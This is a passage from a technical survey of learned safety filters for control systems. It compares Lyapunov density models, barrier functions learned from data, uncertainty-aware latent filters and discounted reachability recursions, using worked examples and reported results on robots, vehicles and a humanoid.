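The threshold had a large effect. To compare the methods, Kang and colleagues express the threshold as the percentage of recorded pairs that the test would reject. In their hopper examples, the robot falls over at 0%, hops to the goal at 50% and stands still at 100%, which keeps it close to the data but doesn't accomplish the task. At 100%, hardly any sampled action can pass, so the fallback policy presumably makes most of the decisions.

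The Lyapunov density model performed best in all three tasks when each method used its own best threshold. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded, and the density and ensemble constraints ranked between the two. Kang and colleagues also added up each method's rewards over a range of thresholds, since a user won't know the best one in advance. They report the results in charts without a table of scores.

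### What the failures measured

The experiments did not directly measure whether the controller stayed near its training data. Kang and colleagues found it unclear how to decide objectively whether a trajectory is in-distribution, so they counted failures instead, such as the hopper falling over. They reasoned that most of the recorded states were not failures, so a failure suggests that the system has left the data. This measure would miss a controller that left the data without failing.

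For the hopper and the lander, the data also included failures. Kang and colleagues manually gave the points where an episode ended early a low log density, three standard deviations below the lowest value that the flow gave to any recorded pair. The backup then carried this label to earlier pairs, as it did with the unfamiliar end of the corridor. For these two tasks, G was therefore trained to keep the controller away from known failures as well as unfamiliar pairs.

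The density baseline appears to use the flow's output without the labels, which would give it less information about failures. Some of the Lyapunov density model's advantage may therefore come from the labels instead of the backup. The glucose task had no such labels, so it better isolates the effect of the backup, but it is also the smallest system.

If the training data contains unlabeled failures, a controller can fail while staying near that data. Suppose state 3 in the corridor is the bottom of a pit, and every player who walks right falls in and stays there with action 0. The pair (3, 0) then has probability 1/8, and G is log 8 in both directions. A controller that uses this function could walk into the pit without violating its constraint.

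The experiments also use a planning horizon of 1, so they show only that the backup helps a controller that looks one step ahead, which is where it should help most. The corridor proves that a density constraint can fail at any horizon, but a planner that checks the density for 10 or 20 steps would probably avoid many dead ends that a one-step planner does not.

Another test on the lander compared discount factors of 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 with three random seeds each, too few to distinguish between settings with similar results. The appendix mentions a ventilator task, but the paper reports no results for it.

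Kang acknowledges that the learned function may itself be wrong for state-action pairs far from its training data, which is the problem it is meant to prevent. A weaker form of the theoretical guarantee still holds despite such errors.

### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

These experiments, from 2022, gave the controller exact state variables. Kang and colleagues extended their analysis to partial observations, which adds an error term, but they did not test the method on camera images. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* tests on camera images a different learning method that needs only demonstrations that are safe throughout.

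An encoder network compresses each 64 × 64 image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. Another network learns control-affine dynamics for the latent state, so the safety filter only has to solve a small convex problem. Each decision takes less than 5 milliseconds, including the time to run the networks.

With signs converted, the barrier function should be negative for states in the demonstrations and positive elsewhere, and the recorded actions should satisfy the barrier condition. The demonstrations contain no examples of these other states, so the method creates some. It trains a model of which actions the demonstrators tend to take in each state. It then samples actions that are unlikely under this model, uses the learned dynamics to predict the state one step after each action, and treats the predicted states as unsafe.

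This shortcut can mislabel states. In the running example with gentle actions, the action −0.5 never occurs at s = 0.5, but it leads straight back to 0.5, a familiar state. The method would therefore count 0.5 as both safe and unsafe.

The filter nevertheless worked well in two simulated tasks. In one, a round robot crosses a room with an obstacle in the middle, and in the other a car drives along a corridor with four right-angled turns. The table gives the percentage of time spent in collision, or outside the room in the navigation task, with the best of three thresholds for each baseline:

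| Filter | Navigation | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement between dynamics models | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Density of the demonstrators' actions | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

At these thresholds, the barrier filter's total correction was also smaller than the density filter's, by about 40% in navigation and about 60% in driving.

Collisions are a better proxy for leaving the training data here than failures were for the hopper. The demonstrations contain no collisions, so every collision means that the system has left the data, although it can also leave without colliding. The baselines were at a disadvantage because they applied the original action unfiltered if none of 200 sampled actions passed the test, whereas the baselines of Kang and colleagues switched to a trained fallback policy. However, the density filter had the advantage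 of access to the true state instead of images.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* acknowledges that its filter does not guarantee invariance. Training only encourages the barrier conditions at sampled points, and the learned function may violate them between those points.

### When a model invents a way out

Filters that work from images often rely on a world model, a network that compresses observations into a latent state z and predicts how z changes with each action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that enters a region missing from the training data. The world model wrongly predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so a filter based on this prediction would allow the car to enter.

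An unfamiliar combination of state and action can lead the model to predict a wrong state that looks like the training data, so checking the predicted state alone doesn't catch the error. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty of each pair (z, a), using several networks that predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data are missing, but where data are plentiful, they should all predict a similar spread of outcomes, even if the outcome is random. The uncertainty u measures the disagreement between the networks and excludes this shared randomness.

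The limit q for u comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds with held-out data. Each held-out trajectory gets a score at least as high as most of its values of u. With 99 trajectories and a tolerance of 5%, for example, q is the 95th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of scoring no higher than q. This limits false alarms for familiar trajectories, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses.

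The filter treats u as an additional state variable. With signs converted, its constraint function is

max{h(z), κ · (u − q)},

where h is positive for failures that the data contain and κ is a positive constant. A discounted form of the reachability recursion carries both kinds of warning back to earlier states. If the task policy's action would lead to a state that fails the safety test, a learned fallback policy takes over.

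Seo and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the true safe set. The training data never entered the failure region. The filter recognised 56% of the unsafe states when it used the density of latent states alone, 87% when it used the density of state-action pairs, and 95% when it used model disagreement. This supports judging pairs instead of states. The threshold mattered more than the measure, since raising q by 0.3 reduced the result for model disagreement from 95% to 43%.

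In a harder simulation, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, using two cameras. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Anything unlike successful attempts | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
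| Known failures and high total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and model disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The version that uses low density is the closest to a Lyapunov density model, because it combines a flow's density with a backup over future states. Adding the density constraint reduced failures from 30% to 24%, but the filter Seo and colleagues prefer, which uses model disagreement, reduced them to 20% and had more successes. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of estimating densities in a high-dimensional latent space.

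They present the filter trained only on successful attempts as representative of both the Lyapunov density model and in-distribution barrier functions. This describes the barrier functions fairly, but it fits the Lyapunov density model less well. Kang and colleagues had failures in their hopper and lander data and marked them by hand, so their method is closer to the filters that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar state-action pairs.

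Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without knocking it over. They trained the world model on 720 attempts, of which 90 were failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with their filter than with one that avoids only known failures. The statistical guarantee covers only the calibration of the uncertainty limit, not the whole filter. They caution that a prediction can be wrong even for a familiar pair.

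### Changing behaviour without retraining

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) builds on the Lyapunov density model but uses it to guide an agent that is already trained. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and predicts its next action from the preceding states and actions.

Before acting, the agent uses a learned world model to imagine several trajectories from its starting state. The method rates each trajectory by how familiar its least familiar state-action pair is, then selects the trajectory with the highest rating. This applies the maximal model's min-max rule to a small sample. A short segment of the selected trajectory becomes a prompt, which the agent treats as its own recent history. The agent then imagines more trajectories from this prompt, and the method picks the one where a Lyapunov-like value does not rise at the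 most steps. The final prompt comes from that trajectory, and the network's weights stay the same throughout.

The prompt influences the agent's actions but doesn't forbid any, so the method offers less protection than a safety filter. Han and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the selected imagined trajectory leaves an invariant set, but the real trajectory may differ.

They tested the method on 12 simulated navigation tasks in which a normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe. For an agent that had learned from cost information, the prompts lowered the average cost from 1.18 to 0.90 while the reward stayed at 0.39. The cost fell in nine tasks and rose in three, and it remained above 1 in three tasks. In a similar test with an agent that had not learned from costs, randomly chosen prompts gave higher costs than the selected ones.

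Han and colleagues explain that density can serve as a proxy for safety because the expert demonstrations are concentrated in safe regions. They acknowledge that the method's safety depends on what the data cover. Their results on simulated walking robots fit this explanation. With expert data, the prompts halved a humanoid's failure rate from 20% to 10%, but with medium-quality data they reduced it only from 97% to 87%. A hopper trained on medium-quality data failed in every episode, with or without the prompts.

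## How are state-action functions learned for physical safety limits?

A controller that stays near its training data is only as safe as that data. A learning method can instead use the physical limits directly if the designer can write them as a constraint function h(s), which is positive wherever the state breaks them. The data then only has to show how the system moves, so it can come from a controller that behaved unsafely.

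*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, by Kanghui He, Shengling Shi and colleagues, describes three ways to learn a state-action control barrier function, whose non-positive values mark the actions that keep the next state in a safe set. All of them work from recorded transitions (s, a, s') and need no formula for the dynamics:

| Method | What it needs besides transitions | Guarantee under learning errors |
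|---|---|---|
| Iterating the recursion | Nothing | None |
| Fitting an expert's trajectories | A controller that is safe from some starting states | Yes, for bounded errors |
| Regression | A known barrier function B(s) | Yes, for bounded errors |

### Iterating the recursion

The least demanding method looks for a solution of the recursion

G(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a' of G(s', a')}.

As with the Lyapunov density model, the recorded next state is enough to compute the right-hand side, and a network trains to match it.

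The recursion can have many solutions. Take a system that never moves, so that s' = s whatever the controller does, with the constraint |s| ≤ 3. The recursion then reduces to V(s) = max{h(s), V(s)}, and any function that is at least h everywhere solves it. One solution is |s| − 3, which marks every state with |s| ≤ 3 as safe. Another is |s| − 1, which wrongly marks the states with 1 < |s| ≤ 3 as unsafe. In the running example, s' = 2s + a with |a| ≤ 1, capping h at 1 even makes the constant function G = 1 a solution, which marks every pair as unsafe. A value that is too high can satisfy the recursion as long as the values at the next state are also too high.

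He and colleagues prove that the smallest solution, G*, has the largest safe set. Any solution G is at least h everywhere, because the right-hand side contains h. If one function is at least as large as another everywhere, it remains so after a backup of both. Repeated backups raise h to G* but leave G unchanged because it is a solution. Therefore G is at least G* everywhere, and G* is non-positive at every pair where G is.

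A solution that is too high rules out some safe states but does not admit unsafe ones. Stopping the iteration early is more dangerous. If the learner starts from max{h(s), h(s')}, the values rise towards G* from below, so some unsafe pairs still have non-positive values when it stops. The backward iteration had the same problem when it stopped at an interval slightly larger than |s| ≤ 1.

To steer training towards the smallest solution, He and colleagues add ρ times the sum of G over the data to the loss, which is otherwise the squared gap between the two sides of the recursion. But if training holds the right-hand side fixed during each update, the added term also puts the best fit ρ/2 below that side at every recorded pair. These shortfalls add up as values are passed backwards, so the value assigned to a violation k steps ahead shrinks by roughly kρ/2, and a large ρ could hide the violation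 completely. In their vehicle study, the safe sets were larger with this term than with a method that lacked it. He and colleagues regard this as the intended effect, though some of the added states may not be safe.

### Adding a discount factor

Most convergence proofs in reinforcement learning require the backup to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeated backups then lead to the same solution from any starting point. The safety recursion is not a contraction. In the capped running example, the constant functions 1 and 2 both solve it, so repeated backups never bring them closer together.

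Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that most later work uses. For state-action functions, with low values safe, it is

G(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), min over a' of G(s', a')}.

This backup is a contraction for γ below 1, because the maximum and minimum can't enlarge a difference between two functions and the factor γ shrinks it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) applies the equation to humanoid robots. It interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

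For any γ below 1, though, any error in the solution makes a state look safer than it is. The right-hand side is a weighted average of h(s) and the undiscounted right-hand side, which is at least as large as h(s), so the discounted solution is never above G*. The computed safe set therefore contains the true one and may also include unsafe states. In the capped running example with γ = 0.9, the state 1.1 has a value of about −0.005 and counts as safe. Yet even the best actions lead to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and then 4.2, which breaks the constraint. The negative values of h in the first few steps outweigh the violation on the fifth. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.88 and the state correctly counts as unsafe.

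In practice the difference may be small. He and colleagues trained both versions in their vehicle study and found similar safe sets. Training stabilized in both cases, although only the discounted version is proven to converge.

Other researchers have tried to get a contraction without moving the boundary of the safe set. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a backup for this purpose and reports close agreement with numerical solutions of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a different quantity, for which high values are safe. A pair gets the value γᵏ if the system reaches a known safe base set after k steps without a violation, and zero if it never does. Discounting changes the size of this value but not whether it is positive. If the base set in the running example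 is |s| ≤ 0.5, the state 0.9 can reach it in three steps and gets 0.729 with γ = 0.9, while 1.5 gets zero. Close to the edge of the safe set, the values become so small that approximation errors can easily make them hard to distinguish from zero.

### Fitting an expert's trajectories

Sometimes the designer already has a controller that is safe from some starting states, such as an emergency-braking routine. He and colleagues then learn two functions together, G(s, a) and a function q(s) whose zero sublevel set is the safe set. Let E be the set of states from which the expert policy π meets the constraint and reaches a target region where safety is no longer in doubt. The conditions are:

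- q(s) ≥ 0 for every state outside E;
- G(s, π(s)) ≤ β · q(s) for every state in E, with β at least 0 and below 1;
- q(s') ≤ G(s, a) for every state in E and every available action.

In any state in E with q(s) ≤ 0, the expert's action has a non-positive G, so a filter always has an action it can accept. Any action it accepts gives q(s') ≤ G(s, a) ≤ 0, so the next state is also in the safe set. Among all functions that meet the conditions, the method searches for the one with the lowest average q, to make the safe set as large as possible. He and colleagues prove that suitable functions exist whenever such an expert does.

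Suppose the expert in the running example is the earlier policy a = −1.5s, which halves the state at every step for |s| ≤ 2/3. The functions q(s) = |s| − 2/3 and G(s, a) = |2s + a| − 2/3 then meet all the conditions. At s = 0.5, the expert's action is −0.75, but the filter accepts any action from −1 to −1/3. The controller can therefore take actions that the expert would not, but the safe set extends only to |s| = 2/3, while the largest possible one extends to |s| = 1.

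The designer must be able to run the expert but doesn't need its formula. He et al. start the expert from many random states. If a run meets the constraint throughout and ends in the target region, they count all its states as belonging to E; otherwise, they count none of them. They then check the conditions only at sampled states and actions. If both functions are linear in their parameters, this gives a linear programme. With neural networks, the conditions become penalties in the training loss, and the networks are not guaranteed to meet them between the samples.

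### Regression from a known barrier function

If a barrier function B(s) is already available, no iteration is necessary. In adaptive cruise control, for example, an engineer may be able to write one down from the distance between two cars. A filter based on B would still need a model to predict s'. He and colleagues avoid this by giving each recorded transition the label

max{h(s), B(s')/β},

where β is the contraction factor of B. They then train a network to predict the label from s and a. With B(s) = |s| − 1 and β = 1 in the running example, a recorded move from 0.8 to 0.9 gets the label −0.1, and a move from 0.8 to 1.6 gets 0.6.

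He and colleagues describe this as their most sample-efficient method. It also has the most restrictive requirement, and they left it out of their vehicle study because they considered it unrealistic to know a barrier function for the vehicle without knowing its dynamics.

### Making the filter quick to solve

If G is a general neural network, the filter's optimisation problem is non-convex, so the solver may be slow or return a poor answer. *State-action control barrier functions*, the 2023 paper in which the same four researchers introduced these functions, avoids this problem by using the form described earlier, which is quadratic and convex in the action. To keep the quadratic term from becoming negative, a designer can write its matrix as LLᵀ and have a network learn L.

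For a single input, the accepted actions then form an interval, and the filter only has to move the proposed action to the nearest point in it. In the running example, the function (2s + a)² − 1 becomes 1.56 + 3.2a + a² at s = 0.8. It is non-positive between −2.6 and −0.6, so with the limit |a| ≤ 1 the filter accepts actions from −1 to −0.6 and changes a proposed action of 0 to −0.6.

Convexity can also rule out safe actions. A car that is too close to a narrow obstacle to stop may still be able to steer around it to the left or right. Its safe steering angles then form two separate intervals, and a convex function can't classify both as safe without including the angles between them that cause a collision, so it has to exclude one side. He et al. acknowledge that the quadratic form is less flexible and may fit the true function less closely, which would require a larger safety margin.

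They tested the idea on a simulated inverted pendulum between elastic walls. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque. This version assumes known dynamics, so they could compute the training labels by optimisation. They started from a small ellipsoid in which the pendulum can stay, then looked for the states from which it can meet the constraint for seven steps and end inside the ellipsoid. Like the growing iteration described earlier, this gives a control-invariant set for any number of steps. They computed labels on a grid of 64,000 state-action pairs and trained on the roughly 40,000 whose values were not too high.

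The test used 551 starting states just inside the edge of the safe set. The filters corrected three fast controllers that were not safe by themselves: a network that imitates model predictive control (a method that plans several steps ahead at every step), a policy from approximate dynamic programming, and a linear controller. The table gives the percentage of runs that met the constraint, with the computing time per step:

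| Filter | Imitation | Dynamic programming | Linear | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 37% | 57% | 0.02 ms |
| Function of the state | 64% | 40% | 57% | 2.3–2.4 ms |
| Quadratic | 70% | 47% | 66% | 0.9–1.1 ms |
| General network | 65% | 40% | 61% | 2.5–3.0 ms |
| Quadratic, tightened limits | 99% | 99% | 93% | 1.0 ms |
| General network, tightened limits | 82% | 82% | 91% | 2.7–3.0 ms |
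| Quadratic, contractive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.9–1.0 ms |
| General network, contractive | 97% | 92% | 95% | 2.0–3.0 ms |

The filters hardly helped without a margin, because the starting states were so close to the edge that small errors in the learned function caused violations. The tightened versions learned from stricter limits than the real ones. In the contractive versions, some action always takes the system a fixed margin inside the safe set, which leaves room for learning errors.

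The quadratic form also outperformed the general network in every comparison, although it is less flexible. According to He and colleagues, the solver often found poor solutions with the general network, whereas the quadratic form gives a convex problem, which has no false optima. Model predictive control needed a horizon of seven steps to reach 100%, and took about 38 milliseconds per step.

### A vehicle among obstacles

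The 2025 study no longer relied on known dynamics and used a larger system. A simulated vehicle has to reach the centre of a square arena with four round obstacles. Its state consists of two position coordinates, speed and heading, and its inputs are acceleration and steering angle. The simulation advances in steps of 0.05 seconds.

The expert was a potential-field controller, which steers as if the target attracted the vehicle and the obstacles repelled it. He and colleagues ran it from 10,000 random starting states for 200 steps each. They used a million random state-action samples to learn from the recursion. The recursion gave the larger safe set, because the expert fails from some states where a better controller would succeed. The expert gets stuck inside an obstacle from one of the starting states they show. The function learned from the expert's trajectories correctly leaves that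 state out of its safe set, but the filter then offers no protection there, and the vehicle breaks the constraint. With the function learned from the recursion, the vehicle drives around the obstacle and reaches the target.

They used the recursion-based function for the main comparison. The alternative was a filter that combines a learned barrier function of the state with a model fitted to data. All 141 starting states were in the safe sets of both learned functions. The table gives the percentage of safe runs, with the total task cost in brackets:

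| Controller | No filter | Filter with fitted model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | 58% (114) | 79% (137) | 100% (154) |
| Attraction and repulsion | 82% (373) | 81% (521) | 100% (156) |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 71% (120) | 79% (141) | 96% (188) |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty for violations | 82% (561) | 89% (571) | 100% (612) |

The fitted model was quite accurate, with a mean squared error of about 0.0002, but its filter still failed in at least a tenth of the runs. He and colleagues suspect that errors in the model and in the barrier function compounded. The low costs of some unfiltered controllers are misleading because a simulated vehicle can presumably take a shortcut through an obstacle.

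The 96% corresponds to five failures in 141 runs. Every run started inside the learned safe set, where a valid barrier function would have prevented all violations, so the learned function was not valid everywhere. The vehicle also rarely has to act far in advance, because it can brake from its top speed of 1 within a distance of about 0.1, in an arena 5.2 wide. A heavier vehicle would be a harder test of the recursion.

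He and colleagues also learned a value function for the task, allowing only accepted actions in its backups. The controller then chose the accepted action with the lowest predicted task cost. It was safe in every run, with a cost of 174, and took about 5 milliseconds per step, compared with 2 to 3 milliseconds for the state-action filter in the table.

Model predictive control was safe in every run with a horizon of 20 or 25 steps, but took 33 or 81 milliseconds, and the latter is longer than the time step. Its cost was around 1,200, which suggests that many runs never reached the target. In one run that stopped short, He and colleagues suspect that the solver had settled on a poor local solution. With a horizon of 15, they report a safety rate of 95.58%. (This can't come from 141 runs, which would give 95.0% or 95.7%.)

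### A filter for human drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al.) bases its racing filter on the undiscounted recursion and approximates the solution with reinforcement learning. The training program interacts with the racing simulator but has no access to its equations. The paper describes the filter as the first barrier-function filter that needs no model in training or in use. He et al. regard this work as parallel to their own.

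A human driver is an unusual nominal controller because no formula describes what the driver will do next. The recursion does not need one, because it uses the best possible later actions, whoever is driving. The study therefore used the same function for every participant, although their skills varied widely. The race car also has few inputs, which makes the nearest acceptable action easier to find. *CrossSafe* (2026) works towards similar filters for robots with different bodies.

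### A filter for a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has many more inputs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues, in *FAITH*, apply a learned state-action filter to one with 29 actuated joints. They have three objections to the standard filter, which picks the nearest acceptable action:

- the nearest action may be a poor one for the task in the long run, especially if the task policy never learned to work with the filter;
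- searching for the nearest action at every step is expensive when there are many inputs;
- the filter has no answer when no action is acceptable.

Their method first learns G from the discounted equation, together with a backup policy that looks for the lowest value in each state. A second network then learns to do the filter's job. For a proposed action a₀, it outputs an action a that makes

‖a − a₀‖² + λ · max{G(s, a) + δ, 0}

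as small as possible, where δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight on safety. At run time the robot only has to evaluate this network, so there is no search. If no action is acceptable, the second term is positive for every action, and with a large λ the network favours the action with the lowest G. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact minimiser comes within D²/λ of the lowest value, where D is the largest distance between two actions. In the running example D is 2, so λ = 400 brings it within 0.01.

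If λ is too small, the formula can select an unsafe action even when a safe one exists. In the running example with no margin, G(s, a) = |2s + a| − 1. Suppose s = 0.8 and the proposed action is 0. With λ = 0.6, the minimum is at a = −0.3, which leads to the unsafe state 1.3. With λ at least 1.2, the minimum is at a = −0.6, the nearest safe action.

Finally, the task policy trains on the task reward alone, but its actions pass through the filter before they are executed. It therefore learns which proposed actions work well after correction. With a perfect filter, this gives the best policy among all safe ones.

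Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a double integrator, a point that accelerates along a line. The rewards lie outside the permitted range, so the best safe policy stays close to the limit. Of the runs that could be safe, all were, with a return of −220.6 against −219.4 for the analytical optimum. Variants of the method tested the objections separately:

- When the task policy trained without the filter, the safety rate fell to 97.5%. In a second task, in which a car drives in a circle, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0.
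- When a search over 1,025 sampled actions replaced the filter network, each decision took 18 times as long. The safety rate in the car task fell from 100% to 97%.
- With a quarter of the chosen λ, almost every run on the double integrator was unsafe. With half of it, almost every run was safe.

The humanoid had to follow a commanded walking speed while keeping its whole body out of protected regions representing nearby people. With *FAITH*, it stayed safe in 99.95% of 4,096 simulated runs, compared with 80% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A much simpler barrier filter, which treats the robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded, performed almost as well. It was equally safe with 90% of the return at one setting, and at another it had practically the same return as *FAITH* but 12 unsafe runs instead of 2.

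The second task began with a push, sometimes too strong for the robot to recover its balance. The robot stayed safe in 85.5% of runs with the learned filter, 84.5% with the best simple filter, and 21.5% with no filter. With the learned filter, it often fell away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance, which counted as safe but made its return about 30% lower than with the simple filter. In runs where every method failed, its deepest intrusion into the region averaged about 7% less with the learned filter than with the best alternative, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

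The advantage over the simple filter is therefore modest on the humanoid. The reported spread covers only differences between episodes, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary across training runs. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the same policies on a physical robot but collected no safety statistics there. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite λ and learning errors.

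### Unsafe samples and extra inputs

All these methods need data about unsafe actions. Suppose the recorded data for the running example never leave |s| ≤ 1. The correct value of G is −2 or lower at every recorded pair, so nothing in training pushes the value at (0.5, 1) above zero, even though this action leads to s = 2 and an unavoidable violation. Unlike methods that keep to familiar data, the safety recursion does not treat a pair's absence from the data as a warning.

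He and colleagues accept that collecting the data will involve violations. In the vehicle study they deliberately sampled positions and speeds beyond the limits, including states inside obstacles. This is only reasonable in a simulator, so the learned function may be wrong for the real vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also keep unsafe transitions from early in training, so that the network doesn't forget them as the task policy improves, and they use the backup policy to collect some of the data. Without the backup policy's data, the average safety rate on the double integrator fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between training runs. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as a general difficulty, because learning a good value takes many samples, but a system that has to stay safe while it learns can make only a few attempts.

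The action variables also enlarge the space that the data has to cover. For the vehicle, G has six inputs, so a million samples are about as dense as a grid with 10 points per axis. A function of the four state variables alone would need only 10,000 samples for the same density. In 2023 He and colleagues called the increase mild, but their 2025 paper lists the greater need for samples and computation among the method's limitations.

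With 29 inputs, no dataset can cover the space evenly, so the function can be accurate only near the states and actions in its training data. Even on the double integrator, Zhang and colleagues claim a close match to the true safe set only along the states the controller visited. For larger systems, He and colleagues suggest exploiting symmetries or simplifying the state description, but leave both to future work.

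## When can a reinforcement-learning critic serve as a Lyapunov function?

The safety recursions for state-action functions keep the worst value along a path, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning critic adds up costs. Training a controller for a task often produces such a critic, so it would be convenient if the controller also kept the state from leaving the critic's sublevel sets.

With a cost g(s, a) of at least zero for each step, the critic for the best possible policy satisfies the familiar equation

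Q(s, a) = g(s, a) + γ · V(s').

### What discounting does to the critic

For a greedy action, Q(s, a) equals V(s), so without discounting the Bellman equation gives V(s') = V(s) − g(s, a). Under the greedy policy, V never increases, so its sublevel set at any finite level is forward-invariant. For any other action, V(s') = Q(s, a) − g(s, a), which is at most Q(s, a). The undiscounted Q is therefore a state-action Lyapunov function wherever it is finite, and a safety filter can also use it.

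The level still has to exclude the states that violate the constraint. For example, if every step in such a state costs at least 100, V is at least 100 there, so any level below 100 excludes those states.

With γ below 1, the greedy action gives V(s') = (V(s) − g(s, a)) / γ. V then does not rise exactly when

g(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ) · V(s).

With γ = 0.9 and V(s) = 10, the step cost must be at least 1 to keep V from rising. If the step cost is 0.5, V rises to about 10.6.

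The right-hand side is a weighted average of all costs from now on, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. V therefore rises whenever the current cost is below that average, which happens when higher costs are still to come. This is a problem for safety, where the cost is often zero until the system fails. It is why V rose from 7.29 to 8.1 in the running example, s' = 2s + a with |a| ≤ 1, where each violation has a cost of 1. V stops rising only once the system violates the constraint at every step.

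Adding a constant to every step cost doesn't help satisfy the condition, since it raises both sides equally. A discount factor γ close to 1 helps, and it also limits how fast V can rise where the condition fails. Because costs are never negative, V can grow by a factor of at most 1/γ per step. With γ = 0.99, that is about 1% per step, which can still double V in 69 steps.

### How high the discount factor has to be

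Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use an example that is the running example without its limit on the actions. The step cost is s² + a², and V is a multiple of s². Solving for the greedy policy at several discount factors gives:

| γ | Next state | Step cost | (1 − γ)V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42s | 3.49s² | 0.42s² |
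| 0.5 | 0.72s | 2.64s² | 1.78s² |
| 1/3 | s | 2s² | 2s² |
| 0.3 | 1.08s | 1.85s² | 1.99s² |

Below γ = 1/3 the condition fails and the state grows, because discounting gives later costs too little weight to justify enough control effort now. At γ = 0.9 the policy is a = −1.58s. For |s| ≤ 0.63 it also respects the limit |a| ≤ 1, so that interval is forward-invariant in the running example itself.

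This check requires V, but Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, start from assumptions about the problem instead. The first is controllability, which roughly means that the controller can reach the target at a reasonable total cost. The second is detectability, which means that the step cost can't stay low while the state stays far from the target. They then prove that, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the optimal policy bring the system into that neighbourhood. For linear systems, their approach also gives a computable bound on the discount factor γ. This bound is conservative, since Long and colleagues report that it requires γ > 0.809 in the example, where 1/3 is enough.

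Detectability matters because the critic condition can hold for an uninformative V. If the step cost in the example were a² alone, choosing a = 0 at every step would incur zero cost. V would then be zero everywhere and the condition would hold as 0 ≥ 0, even though the state doubled at every step.

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, work with a condition much closer to the one for the critic. They require

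V(s) ≤ C · min over a of g(s, a), with C < 1/(1 − γ).

This is the critic condition with a margin, so V shrinks at every step to at most (C − 1)/(Cγ) times its previous value. With γ = 0.9 and C = 5, it falls by at least 11% per step. If the condition fails only close to the target, the system still reaches a small region around it and stays there.

Gaitsgory and colleagues can also handle the cost a² with states constrained to |s| ≤ 1 and actions to |a| ≤ 2. They choose a function λ of the state and add λ(s) − γλ(s') to each step cost. These terms cancel in the discounted total except for λ at the starting state, so the best actions stay the same. V becomes V + λ, which may be a Lyapunov function even if V is not. In this example, λ(s) = −1.5s² and the optimal policy gives s' = s/(2γ), so the state approaches zero for any γ above 0.5. The detectability assumption fails here, so neither approach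 makes the other redundant.

With more than one state variable, V may rise on the way to the target. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) examines a linear system with two state variables in which the optimal policy is unstable only for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. Below 0.02 the controller does almost nothing, but this system is stable without control. The strict critic condition holds only for γ of at least 0.97, while the paper's weaker condition proves stability for γ of at least 0.30.

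The weaker condition doesn't make the sublevel sets of V invariant, though. At γ = 0.5 the system converges, but from some states V does not fall. The designer needs a different function to get a safe set. De Brusse and colleagues prove that adding a suitable quadratic term to γV gives one whenever the policy is stable.

Random disturbances weaken the result further. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, meaning the state keeps returning to a region but may leave it in between.

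### Restricting the actions and leaving the critic alone

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), the designer supplies a target set T and a function L of the state that is separate from the critic. Outside T, the agent may use only actions that lead into T or lower L by at least Δ. The critic only helps the agent choose among the permitted actions, so it can be any function, whether or not it is a Lyapunov function.

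The agent then reaches T from s within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. L never exceeds its starting value before the agent reaches T. The condition holds at every state outside T and for every permitted action, so the guarantee covers an agent that is still learning or exploring at random.

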